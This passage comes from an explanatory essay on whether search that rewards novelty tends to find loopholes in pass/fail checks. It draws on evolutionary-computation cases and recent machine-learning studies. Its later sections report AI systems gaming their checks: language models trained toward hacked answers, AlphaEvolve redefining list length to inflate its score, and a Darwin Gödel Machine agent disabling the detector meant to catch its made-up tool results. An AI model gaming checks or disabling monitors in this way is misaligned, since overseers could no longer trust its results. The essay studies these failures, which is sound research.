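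Uniform sampling is therefore a fair approximation late in a long run, when the behaviour space is small and the archive is large. None of these experiments included a threshold check, so applying the result to the passing set is an inference. It could fail if the check splits that set into separate regions that mutation cannot move between.

### What even sampling does to the odds

Suppose the passing set covers 1,000 cells of behaviour space, of which 20 contain only loopholes and 980 contain only intended candidates. We draw 500 passing candidates from an ordinary generator and another 500 by sampling the cells uniformly. Each draw from the generator has a 0.1% chance of landing in the gap, spread evenly over the 20 loophole cells. Under uniform sampling every cell is equally likely, so the chance is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

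If *s* is the share of samples that land in the gap, the chance of finding at least one loophole in 500 independent draws is 1 − (1 − s)⁵⁰⁰. The expected number of different gap cells found is 20 × [1 − (1 − s/20)⁵⁰⁰].

| | Ordinary generator | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples in the gap | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance of at least one loophole | 39% | 99.996% |
| Expected number of loophole candidates | 0.5 | 10 |
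| Expected number of different gap cells | 0.5 | about 8 |

The designer would more likely than not see no loopholes with the ordinary generator, but would almost certainly see several kinds with uniform sampling. Even if mutation could reach only five of the 20 gap cells, the chance of finding at least one loophole would be 92%, and the search would find about two of the five. These figures illustrate the size of the effect but don't predict any particular run, because real searches don't draw independent samples.

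The advantage depends entirely on the assumption that loopholes are rarer in the generator's output than in behaviour space. Some loopholes are easy to find by chance. GenProg's sleeping programs did nothing, for example, and many random edits to a program might have that result. If an ordinary generator put 10% of its samples in the gap, it would produce about 50 loophole candidates in 500 samples, compared with 10 from uniform sampling. A reward for difference would then steer the search away from the loophole.

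The gain over ordinary sampling may be small in practice. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) compared archives built by novelty search with archives built by random sampling, grouping the contents to find distinct swarm behaviours. Novelty search brought only minimal gains on average, and with one way of representing behaviour, random sampling always did better. The researchers suspected that novelty search had picked up more uninteresting behaviours. They weren't looking for loopholes, and a behaviour they found uninteresting could still be one, but the result is a reason not to assume a twentyfold advantage.

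The advantage disappears if the behaviour measure does not separate loopholes from intended candidates. Suppose the generator's rate is still 0.1%, but the loopholes are scattered through all the cells, so that 1 in 1,000 of the candidates it produces in any cell is a loophole. Uniform sampling still visits every cell equally often, but the generator determines which candidate turns up within each cell. The share in the gap is therefore back to 0.1%, the chance of at least one loophole is 39%, and the expected number is 0.5. This is the situation in Kistemaker and Whiteson's oversized blocks, where the search within a block was random.

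MAP-Elites complicates this case because it compares candidates within a cell by score. If the loophole improves the score, as lunging improves distance or speed, a single candidate that uses it can displace the intended one and stay in the cell, even though the reward for difference did not find the loophole.

### Rare cases and borderline cases

People sometimes say more loosely that divergent search finds edge cases, which can mean either rare cases or cases close to a limit. The lunging robot is rare, but its sensor readings of 0.5 are well below the limit of 1. A robot that walks steadily at 0.98 is close to the limit and may be ordinary.

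The novelty score rewards rarity. Whether it also leads to the limit depends on what the search records and how many dimensions the space has. The volume of a ball in *n* dimensions grows as its radius to the power *n*, as in the formula that Bowman and Grindrod use, so a ball with 95% of the full radius holds 0.95ⁿ of the volume. The rest lies in the outer 5%:

| Dimensions | Share of volume in the outer 5% of the radius |
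|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 50 | 92% |

If the passing set were a 50-dimensional ball and the search sampled it uniformly, nearly all the candidates would be close to the limit, even though the search doesn't favor that region. If the check instead capped all 50 recorded quantities, the passing set would be a box, and 92% of uniformly sampled candidates would be within 5% of at least one cap.

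Few of the examples so far look like this. Maze experiments usually record a final position, which has two dimensions. In the corridor, the search records only the stopping point as behaviour, so the calculation does not apply to speed readings. The result also depends on how many quantities the check limits. If the search records 50 quantities in a box-shaped space and the check caps only one, the top 5% of that quantity's range holds 5% of the volume, however many others there are.

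The edge of what the search has explored so far is easy to confuse with the check's limit, but they are different boundaries. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), notes that some actions near the edge of the explored area may lead beyond it and so have much higher expected novelty. The nearest-neighbour score also favours behaviours at this edge. In a row of behaviours one metre apart, with *k* = 2, a robot in the middle has its nearest neighbours 1 metre away on either side and scores 1, while the robot at the end has them at 1 and 2 metres and scores 1.5.

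This boundary moves as the search expands. It reaches the check's limit only if the search records the quantity that the check measures and has already spread that far. Suppose the designer records top speed readings as well as stopping points. The search would fill the range up to 1 metre per second. Any robot with a higher reading would score zero, so robots just below 1 would be at the edge of the explored range. Doncieux and colleagues tried a variant that rewarded distance beyond the explored region. It drove the population to the borders and kept it there, whereas ordinary novelty search kept returning to the interior.

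A robot can be close to a limit without being in the gap. A robot at 0.98 may be exactly what the designer wanted. If the sensor reads 3% low, the robot is actually moving at about 1.01, which is a mild loophole. She should worry more about robots whose readings have little to do with how dangerous they are, and those robots can have any reading in the accepted range.

### Directed search concentrates on a loophole

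A directed search can find the lunging robot too. If the score were distance covered, subject to the speed rule, the lunging robot at 15 metres would beat every robot that stayed within the limit, and the program would breed from it until most of the population lunged. In a novelty search, however, each lunging robot near 15 metres reduces the reward for the next one.

Moya and colleagues analyse concentration in a setting where loopholes score no higher than correct answers. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains language models using an automated check that gives each answer 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let *p* be the probability that the check accepts an answer, and let *q*, the hacked share, be the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then *p*(1 − *q*). Training raises *p* but does not constrain *q*.

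Say that acceptance rises from 40% to 80% while the hacked share rises from 25% to 75%. Correct answers fall from 30% of the total to 20%, and hacks rise from 10% to 60%, although the reward has doubled. In general, correctness falls whenever the loss from the shift towards hacks outweighs the gain from higher acceptance:

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The check pays hacks and correct answers equally, so something else has to make the hacked share grow. Moya and colleagues identify two mechanisms. Write s with a subscript G, H or N for the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters most increases the log-probability of correct answers, hacks or rejected answers. The hacked share grows exactly when

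(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term, which they call hack bias, is never negative. It arises because hacks contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so all else being equal, a model that already hacks a lot gets pushed further towards hacking. The first term, leakage, is positive when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, the hacked share shrinks.

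In experiments with a simplified learning problem, the outcome depended on what share of accepted answers were hacks at the start. At 10%, correctness and acceptance rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of training, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, so about 98% of the accepted answers were hacks.

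The researchers had planted this loophole and shown the model examples of its use before training began, so the figure is little evidence of how often this happens unprompted. The theory assumes idealised training and a fixed check that never rejects a correct answer, and its growth condition describes only a single moment. The experiment does show how completely a directed search can settle on a loophole that earns no more reward than the right answer.

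In the cell illustration, uniform sampling put only 2% of candidates in the gap, but those covered about eight kinds of loophole. The language model put nearly all of its candidates into one kind. The divergent search is much safer for someone who picks a single passing candidate at random, but someone who deploys the whole archive, or lets other people choose from it, has more kinds of failure to deal with.

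Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor whose only information about correctness is the check's verdicts cannot tell a training run full of hacks from one with none, because the record would look the same either way. To reduce hacking without losing correct answers, they needed audits that showed whether some of the accepted answers were right. Correcting the training with those audits brought correctness to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

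The designer in the corridor already has some information of this kind. If the archive lists a robot that passed the speed rule and stopped 15 metres away, she can work out from that distance that the robot must have broken the limit and that the rule has failed. The same unusual distance was the reason for the robot's novelty score.

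## Cases from evolutionary computation

Researchers who evolve programs and robots have reported many candidates that met a requirement but defeated its purpose. A case directly supports the claim about divergent search only if the search rewarded difference and the candidate got past a pass/fail check. Most of the famous cases come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, and they usually meet at most one of these conditions.

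### The robot that walked on its elbows

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) set out to build a walking robot that could recover from an injury, such as a broken leg, in under two minutes. They first used MAP-Elites to collect thousands of different gaits in simulation, so that a damaged robot could try a few and keep one that still worked.

Each gait was a set of 36 numbers that controlled the joints of the robot's six legs. The program simulated five seconds of walking and recorded every 30 milliseconds which legs were touching the ground. It then placed the gait in a map of 5⁶ = 15,625 cells according to the share of time each leg spent in contact, using five values per leg (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%). The first 400 gaits were random. After that, the program repeatedly picked a stored gait at random, copied it with a 5% chance of changing each number,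 simulated the copy, and scored it by distance travelled. After 40 million iterations, the map held about 13,000 gaits, filling roughly five-sixths of its cells.

One cell was for gaits in which no foot touches the ground. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team thought this cell would be impossible to fill. When they found a gait in it, they watched the video and saw the robot flip onto its back and walk on its elbows with its feet in the air. The measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position did not count against it.

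The rules of MAP-Elites suggest how the search found this solution. A robot lying on its back has no foot on the ground, so it belongs in that cell. Because the cell was empty, the program would have kept the first such robot even if it went nowhere. That robot could then serve as a parent, and any descendant that dragged itself forward a little would have replaced it. If this is what happened, the reward for difference preserved a robot that couldn't walk long enough for selection on distance to produce descendants that could.

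The elbow gait is probably not a loophole. Zero foot contact was one of thousands of cells, not a condition that gaits had to meet. Lehman and colleagues list the gait among solutions that were unexpected but valid. It also suits the purpose of the collection, since a robot with broken feet might need a way to move without them.

However, the six numbers did not always measure what they were meant to. Cully and colleagues describe them as showing how much each leg is involved in a gait, and define them by whether each leg is in contact with the ground. An elbow is part of a leg, so the simulator must have been recording only foot contact. The difference hardly matters for an upright robot, because its legs bear weight through their feet. But when the robot moves on its back, all six numbers are zero even though its legs are still propelling it.

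The elbow gait could become a loophole if someone turned the same measurement into a rule. Suppose a designer wanted a robot that rolls or slides without using its legs, and accepted any robot with 0% foot contact. The elbow-walker would pass, even though it isn't what she wanted. It might suit another designer who only wanted to keep muddy feet off a clean floor. Neither designer would have thought to rule it out in advance if they believed, as the team did, that a robot couldn't walk without its feet touching the ground.

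A search can find this kind of gait without a reward for difference. In *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks*, Brych and Cully (2020) compared the two methods on a simulated robot designed to resemble the one in the 2014 study. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a common reinforcement-learning method that adjusts one controller to increase its expected reward. The reward was the distance the robot covered in five seconds. When the controller's only input was a clock signal, PPO quite often produced robots that flipped over and walked upside down. Brych and Cully attribute this to the shape of the model's legs, whose lower segments extend past the knees and give an overturned robot something to push with.

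Brych and Cully regard the upside-down gait as a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve even though better ones exist elsewhere. PPO's robots covered a median of 1.5 metres, compared with 3 metres for the best robots from MAP-Elites. A directed search can therefore reach the odd gait and get stuck there. Brych and Cully did not count how often each method produced the gait, and they used different controllers and a different simulator from the 2014 study, so their result does not show which method flips robots over more often.

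The 2014 study did include a threshold check for tests on the physical robot. A camera estimated how far the robot had walked, and if damage made the robot flip over, the estimate could be wrong by several metres. The team therefore treated any reading below zero or above 2 metres as zero. The upper limit was sensible, because an undamaged robot using its chosen gait covered about 1.6 metres in five seconds, but a false reading of 1 metre would have passed. The search had few chances to exploit such errors, because the robot usually settled on a gait within about 16 trials, compared with 40 million in the simulated search.

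### The disabled gripper

The other MAP-Elites case fits the argument better. Ecarlat and colleagues, whose work Lehman and colleagues describe, used the algorithm to find robot-arm controllers that would move a small box to as many different places as possible. In the normal set-up, the arm could push the box around the table, pick it up, and even throw it into a basket.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm to push the box clumsily over a limited area. Instead, the search produced controllers that swept the gripper across the table and struck the box at an angle that forced the fingers apart and wedged the box firmly between them. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

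This case has the same structure as the corridor, where only a robot that broke the speed limit could get past the 10-metre mark. Pushing could put the box in some places but not others. The search rewarded controllers for putting the box in new places, so once pushing had filled the easy ones, many of the remaining rewards went to controllers that got around the restriction. All four premises appear to hold: the restriction had a gap, the gap led to different recorded outcomes, the search rewarded those outcomes, and mutation could reach them.

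However, the researchers used no pass/fail check. They changed the arm itself and assumed this would prevent grasping. If they had instead left the gripper working and rejected every controller that commanded it to open, the case would match the claim exactly. A controller that used the box to force the fingers apart would have passed that check, provided the fingers still gave way.

There was also no directed search for comparison. An older case suggests that a directed search might have done the same. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a robot arm to a target point in the air. After a change to their simulator, evolution took five times as long. A bug had disabled the arm's main motor, so it could no longer turn directly towards distant targets. The evolved networks slowly swung the elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia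 turned the whole robot. They repeated this until the arm reached the target.

This search rewarded progress towards the target and still found a way around a disabled motor. Nobody had disabled the motor on purpose, so the networks did not bypass a deliberate restriction. The extra time suggests that the workaround was hard to find, but reaching distant targets depended on it, so the directed search strongly rewarded finding it.

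### Ofria's digital organisms

Charles Ofria's experiment has the clearest pass/fail check of any case in the collection. He was studying how digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, evolve to cope with high mutation rates. In his system, organisms that performed certain computing tasks could run their code faster, and so replicated faster. To separate this advantage from robustness to harmful mutations, Ofria had to stop replication rates from improving.

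He configured the system to screen every mutant:

1. When a mutation occurred, the system paused the experiment.
2. It measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment.
3. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system removed it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Replication rates were constant at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise. He eventually discovered that the test environment gave every organism the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They seemed not to replicate in the test, so the system kept them, and in the normal environment they replicated faster than their ancestors. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal playing dead in front of a predator.

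The lunging robot passes the speed rule in the same way, by being slow whenever the sensor takes a reading. Neither the robot nor the organism needs to understand the test. If the test always uses the same input, an organism can pass it through a mutation that stops it from copying itself when it receives that input.

The halting response also seems to have disabled the check for a whole line of descent. The rule compared each mutant's measured rate with its parent's. If the parent's rate was zero, a mutant that inherited the halting response would also measure zero, which is not an increase. Every later improvement in speed could then pass, however large it was. The response had to evolve only once, and the organisms that inherited it benefited more from it with each new improvement.

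Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test. If it passed, it could replicate faster in the normal environment.

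Half of these mutants die in the test, so it may not be obvious why the strategy pays. Suppose that an ordinary organism leaves 2 descendants per generation, and that one that performs the task half the time leaves 3 on average. Start with 100 of each, and assume that only new mutants face the test:

| | Ordinary organisms | Organisms that perform the task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 100 | 100 |
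| After the test | 100 | 50 |
| One generation later | 200 | 150 |
| Two generations later | 400 | 450 |
| Five generations later | 3,200 | 12,150 |

The gain keeps compounding after the one-time loss. These numbers are invented, and a real population has limited room to grow, but they show why a check that each lineage faces only occasionally can fail even if it catches half of the offenders.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. The new rule measured replication in the environment he cared about, so there was no separate test in which an organism could behave differently.

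Random inputs were enough to fix a similar problem in an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune. They wanted neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat, but their program always alternated food and poison. Networks evolved that ignored the objects almost completely and reversed their last choice. Randomising the order fixed this. An organism in Ofria's system only had to be lucky once, but a network that reversed its last choice would now be wrong about half the time and would keep being penalised for its mistakes.

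Ofria's organisms had no fitness function and no novelty score. Those that copied themselves faster left more descendants, so selection pushed steadily in one direction, as in a directed search. This pressure opposed the check, which removed exactly the mutants that selection favoured. The case is good evidence that a pass/fail check can fail badly under selection, but it did not involve a reward for difference.

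### GenProg and the aircraft brake

GenProg, the program-repair system whose processes slept forever under a processor limit, was also a directed search. It scored each candidate program by the number of pass/fail tests it passed.

In one evaluation, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The tests didn't check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. A human programmer would take that requirement for granted, and Lehman and colleagues attribute the omission to people writing such tests with human coders in mind.

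The sleeping programs exploited a different kind of omission, the lack of a limit on total elapsed time. The processor limit did check a measured quantity against a threshold, but the programs that defeated it stayed far below that threshold.

In another experiment, the researchers scored each program by comparing its output with the correct output, which they had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores although they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the files when it ran, so the scoring code had nothing to compare against and gave full marks to that program and all its peers. This differs from the other two cases because the program changed the check itself. The gaps in a check are all present before the search begins only if candidates cannot alter the code or data that the check depends on.

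Feldt's search for aircraft brake software, the case in which a huge force overflowed to zero, was also directed and had no pass mark. The plane's hook caught a cable attached to two drums, and the evolved software controlled the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. This made him suspicious, and after finding no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, he checked the simulator.

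The speed of discovery also matters for the claim about divergent search, because sampling behaviour space uniformly loses its advantage when an ordinary generator often produces loopholes. If a brake controller can get a perfect score by applying enormous force, many randomly varied controllers may do so by accident. Lehman and colleagues say that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than achieving the intended outcome. When it is, a search will find the loophole early with or without a reward for difference.

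Watson and Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook solution is to steer gently from side to side, but many of their robots spun in circles that drifted towards the light. They found that an extremely large part of the genetic search space produced spinning, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance and took up a tiny part. Spinning was a legitimate solution that coped better with differences between robots, and it seemed strange only because the researchers had expected the rarer one.

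Other loopholes are far from anything people would try. Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system twice as good as two earlier designs that other researchers had thought were probably optimal. It met all the formal specifications, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The specifications didn't limit thickness, presumably because no optical engineer would have needed them to. A reward for difference might well help a search reach designs like this, but here selecting for a better score was enough.

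### Program evolution with language models

In newer systems, a language model writes the changes to each program. This makes some loopholes easier to reach, because the model can write a working piece of code in one step that random mutation would have to assemble by chance.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. Each user supplied a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluation function that scored every candidate. AlphaEvolve could not modify the evaluation function, but it still frequently raised the score without making useful progress, which the paper calls reward hacking. One user said that often, when an experiment seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating."

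Another user reported that AlphaEvolve had created its own type of list and redefined "length" for it. This can defeat an evaluator without changing the evaluator's code. Suppose the task is to place as many points as possible under some constraint, and the evaluator counts the points by checking the length of the returned list. A specially written list could hold 10 points but return a length of 1,000, so the evaluator would count 1,000 points.

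Bäuerle and colleagues do not report what share of experiments went wrong in this way. An agent that looked for known reward hacks before each run caught many common ones, but new ones still emerged during the search. Most of the evaluation functions returned scores, although users sometimes added constraints. One user wanted the best score "that has no violations", which amounts to a directed search with a threshold check.

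*MadEvolve* describes AlphaEvolve as one of the systems built around methods like MAP-Elites, so AlphaEvolve probably rewards difference to some extent. But the users were looking for the best score, and the reported hacks all raised the score. The study did not test AlphaEvolve without the diversity mechanism, so it cannot show whether that mechanism made hacks more common.

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe both the search and the loophole in more detail in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. When a language model processes a long prompt, it stores information about every token, or fragment of text, in a memory called the KV cache. An eviction policy is a short program that selects which tokens to drop from the cache to save space. They evolved such policies using OpenEvolve, an open-source system in the tradition of AlphaEvolve, and scored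 each policy by how well the language model did with it on RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks.

Two of Poudel and colleagues' runs produced policies that were supposed to discard 88% of the cache but discarded nothing. They scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, compared with 95.7 for the full cache. An edit had removed the few characters of code that kept only the chosen tokens, so the policies returned every token in a different order. The evaluator used during evolution never checked how many tokens they returned. When the team restored the missing code, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, well below the 84.6 of the team's best policy.

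The loophole was a missing check, not a badly chosen limit. An eviction policy is meant to save memory, but the score measured only how well the model performed afterwards, and the model performs best with the whole cache. Selection therefore favoured any program that avoided discarding tokens, just as selection in Ofria's system favoured any organism that replicated faster.

OpenEvolve rewards difference. It keeps programs in a MAP-Elites grid with two axes, program length and how much the code differs from other code, and it divides the population into separate groups called islands. It also chooses parents partly by how recent they are. To enter the archive, a program had to score at least 45 on a small sample of the benchmark. The study therefore combines a search that rewards difference with a fixed threshold, at least in its design.

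The reward for difference probably did little to find this loophole. Both axes of the grid describe a program's code, and neither records how many tokens it keeps. Deleting a few characters barely changes the code's length or wording, so the new program would most likely fall in its parent's cell or a neighbouring one. If it fell in its parent's cell, it would replace the parent because of its higher score. This is the situation in which the behaviour measure does not separate loopholes from ordinary candidates. If the grid had recorded the share of tokens kept, a policy that kept 100% would have occupied its own region, and anyone who looked at the grid would have noticed it.

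Poudel and colleagues did vary the diversity settings, though not to study loopholes:

| Run (500 iterations each) | Islands | Population | Temperature | Kept every token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 200 | 0.7 | No |
| Raised diversity, 1 | 9 | 400 | 0.7 | No |
| Raised diversity, 2 | 9 | 400 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Raised diversity, 3 | 9 | 400 | 1.2 | No |
| Raised diversity, 4 | 12 | 600 | 0.9 | Yes |

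Temperature controls how random the language model's edits are. Two of the four runs with raised settings found the loophole and the original run did not, but one run at the original settings is too few for a comparison. If every run had a 50% chance of finding the loophole whatever its settings, the original run would still have missed it half the time. The run with the highest temperature also missed it, although its edits were so noisy that its best policy scored only 20.6. All five runs used the MAP-Elites grid, so we can't tell from them what would have happened without it.

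A separate run of 1,500 iterations found the same loophole through a different edit. At iteration 1,073, its best policy scored 90.7 by legitimate means. At iteration 1,264, a new policy that again kept every token took first place with 95.6. The edit was in a part of the program that comments marked as off limits. Poudel and colleagues had assumed that OpenEvolve would enforce those markers, but it did not, and its default instructions to the language model did not mention them.

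*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The system starts with one agent and builds an archive of its descendants. A new agent enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase, a rule close to a minimal criterion. Agents with high benchmark scores or few offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has a nonzero chance.

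In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to try to fix a fault in the underlying language model, which sometimes made up the results of tools it had never run. They wrote a detector for this behaviour and scored each agent on three tasks, with a maximum average of 2. Over 150 iterations, one agent made real progress and scored 1.67. Another scored 2 by changing its own code in a way that stopped the detector from working, without fixing the fault. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the code was visible.

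Preferring parents with few offspring spreads the search over neglected branches of the family tree. It doesn't measure whether an agent behaves differently from earlier ones, so it is a weaker and less direct reward for difference than a novelty score. The agent that gamed the detector was only two modifications away from the original, so a search that always built on its best agent so far could plausibly have reached it too. The detector's verdicts also fed into a score, so this was not a case of an agent getting past a fixed threshold.

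### How the cases sort

The table sorts the main cases by whether the search rewarded difference and whether the test that mattered was pass/fail.

| Case | Was difference rewarded? | Was the test pass/fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow-walking robot | Yes, by filling empty cells | No, any amount of foot contact was acceptable |
| Forced-open gripper | Yes, by moving the box to new places | No, the restriction was a disabled part |
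| Upside-down walking with PPO | No | No, the score was distance |
| Ofria's organisms | No | Yes |
| GenProg's empty list | No | Yes, with the passes added up into a score |
| GenProg's deleted files | No | No, the score was similarity to the target |
| GenProg's sleeping programs | No | Yes, a limit on processor use |
| Aircraft brake | No | No, the score was mechanical stress |
| AlphaEvolve's redefined list | Probably in part | Mostly no, users supplied scores |
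| Cache eviction | In part, for differences in code | In part, a pass mark of 45 and then a score |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | In part, through parents with few offspring | No, the detector fed a score |

No case has a clear yes in both columns. The cache study nominally comes closest, but its reward for difference did not detect the loophole. The gripper is the best example of a reward for difference leading a search around a restriction, and Ofria's organisms are the best example of selection defeating a pass/fail check. Combining the two into one prediction is still an inference. The directed cases support the first premise, that checks and scores leave gaps, but provide little evidence about whether divergent search finds more of them.

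Most of the cases come from directed search, but this is not evidence against the claim either, because nobody knows how many searches of each kind found no loopholes. Directed search is much more common in engineering. Suppose researchers had run 1,900 directed projects and 100 divergent ones, and loopholes turned up in 10% of the directed projects and 30% of the divergent ones. There would be 190 directed cases and only 30 divergent ones, even though divergent search was three times as likely to find a loophole.

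Lehman and colleagues gathered their stories in a way that makes rates even harder to estimate. They sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. A story was included only if it surprised a researcher, the researcher remembered it and sent it in, and the organisers thought it good enough to pick. Dull loopholes would tend to be left out, and researchers whose checks worked had no such story to submit.

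Ordinary papers don't show how often search finds loopholes, because researchers usually fix a loophole and publish only the final, successful experiment. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them. A survey would give a better estimate, but it could not separate the effect of rewarding difference from everything else that varies between projects. Measuring that effect would require running the same task with the same check, once with the reward for difference and once without, and counting the loopholes in each run.

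## Experiments that add a reward for difference

Four recent studies come close to that experiment. In each one, researchers added a reward or rule for difference to a search that already had a fixed standard to meet, though none of the studies was designed to test the claim about divergent search. The researchers trained language models on maths problems in two of the studies, looked for weaknesses in an ice hockey game in another, and had AI agents look for ways to make other models safer in the fourth.

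### Irrelevant text after a correct answer

Reinforcement learning tends to make a language model's responses more alike. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that a conventionally trained model, asked 100 times to recommend a city to visit, chose Tokyo 97 times. A model trained with an added reward for difference named 11 different cities in 100 tries.

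Their method has the model write several responses to each prompt, usually four. An embedding model, which is a separate neural network, turns each response into a vector, so that responses with similar meanings point in similar directions. The diversity score grows with the volume that the vectors span, and each response earns credit for what it adds to that volume. For a group of just two responses with similarity *c*, where 1 means they point the same way, the credit works out as

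ln[(4 − c²) / 2]

Two correct solutions to the same word problem use the same numbers in much the same order, so their similarity might be 0.95, and each receives a reward of 0.44. If both then continue onto unrelated subjects and their similarity drops to 0.3, each receives 0.67.

On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems, Chen and colleagues at first rewarded the model only for diversity and a correct final answer. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random or irrelevant text, which raised its diversity score. In one example, the prompt says that Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver coins, and asks how many coins she has in total. The model correctly worked out 110, then wrote an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a long sum of powers of 5 and started to solve it.

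This case combines an explicit reward for difference with a clear pass/fail check, which none of the cases from evolutionary computation do, and all four premises of the argument seem to hold. The check covered only the final answer, so the rest of the response went unchecked. Extra text changed the response's vector, the diversity score rewarded that change, and a model trained on maths could easily produce another maths problem. However, the check was not quite a minimal criterion, because a response with a wrong answer could still earn diversity credit.

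Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the reward for irrelevant text by multiplying the diversity credit by the similarity between the response and the prompt. The model still earned credit by adding text that was only superficially related. For example, after correctly calculating that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to 5 hours a week, it made up and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog. It gave the answer to the dog problem, 14, in the same format as the real answer, so the check presumably used only the first answer.

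Replacing the final-answer check with a reward model, a neural network that rates the quality of the whole response, did work. The irrelevant text no longer appeared, and the reward for difference did little harm. The model solved 76.3% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 76.8% for a model trained without that reward. Given ten attempts, it solved 91.2%, compared with 87.9% for the other model. But even with the reward model, single-attempt accuracy fell to 63.5% when the researchers changed the settings to put much more emphasis on diversity.

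The study is good evidence that this loophole exists, but it gives little evidence of how common it is, because Chen and colleagues show two examples and do not report how often it happened. They also report no run that used the final-answer check without the diversity term. Without that comparison, it is hard to rule out that the model would have run on into another problem anyway, since they started from a base model, which has learned mainly to continue text. The failed patch suggests that the reward for difference was at least partly responsible, since the extra text became more relevant once relevance was rewarded. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and could write only 256 tokens per response, which left little room for anything more elaborate.

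### Rewarding difference only in correct answers

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes a similar method called DIVER. In their main experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote eight responses to each maths problem. A program scored each response 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and added a small bonus for differing from the other seven.

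The experiments measured difference in two ways. The first compares the wording of the responses. The second is the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response. A model can easily raise both by writing more. A response scores 0 on the second measure if it has four formulas and other responses use all of them. If the model adds twelve irrelevant formulas that no other response uses, the score rises to 12/16, or 0.75.

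Hu and colleagues expected some gaming of this kind, so they compared four ways of awarding the bonus:

| Responses that could earn the bonus | What happened |
|---|---|
| All responses | Length exploded and test results became much worse |
| Wrong responses only | Length exploded and test results became much worse |
| All responses, with a penalty for length | Length stayed under control, but accuracy was still poor |
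| Correct responses only | Test results stayed good, without the same gaming |

The final version, DIVER, averaged 43.1 on six sets of maths problems, compared with 40.7 for the same kind of training without the bonus.

A small bonus could do so much damage partly because of how the training compares responses. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong. Seven of them earn a bonus of 0.04, and a long, rambling one earns 0.065, the most that the paper's settings allow at the start of training. After the adjustment, the rambling response has a reward of about 2.6. Without bonuses, the only correct response in a group of eight would also get about 2.6. Training would therefore push the model as strongly towards rambling as towards solving the problem.

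If only correct responses can earn the bonus, every response in this group gets zero, so training doesn't reward the model for rambling. Minimal criteria novelty search applies the same rule.

The result counts partly against the claim about divergent search, because a threshold check can restrain such a search as well as be exploited by it. If combining a reward for difference with a pass/fail check were enough to cause gaming, the correct-only version should have had the problem, but it was the version that avoided it. In the versions that failed, the check did reject the long wrong answers, but the model produced them anyway because the bonus did not depend on passing.

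But it counts only partly against the claim, because the correct-only rule doesn't stop a model from padding a correct answer. The response about Gretchen's 110 coins would still have earned the bonus, despite its irrelevant question. The arithmetic is also the same when all eight responses are right, so the most unusual one still ends up with a large adjusted reward, however small its bonus was.

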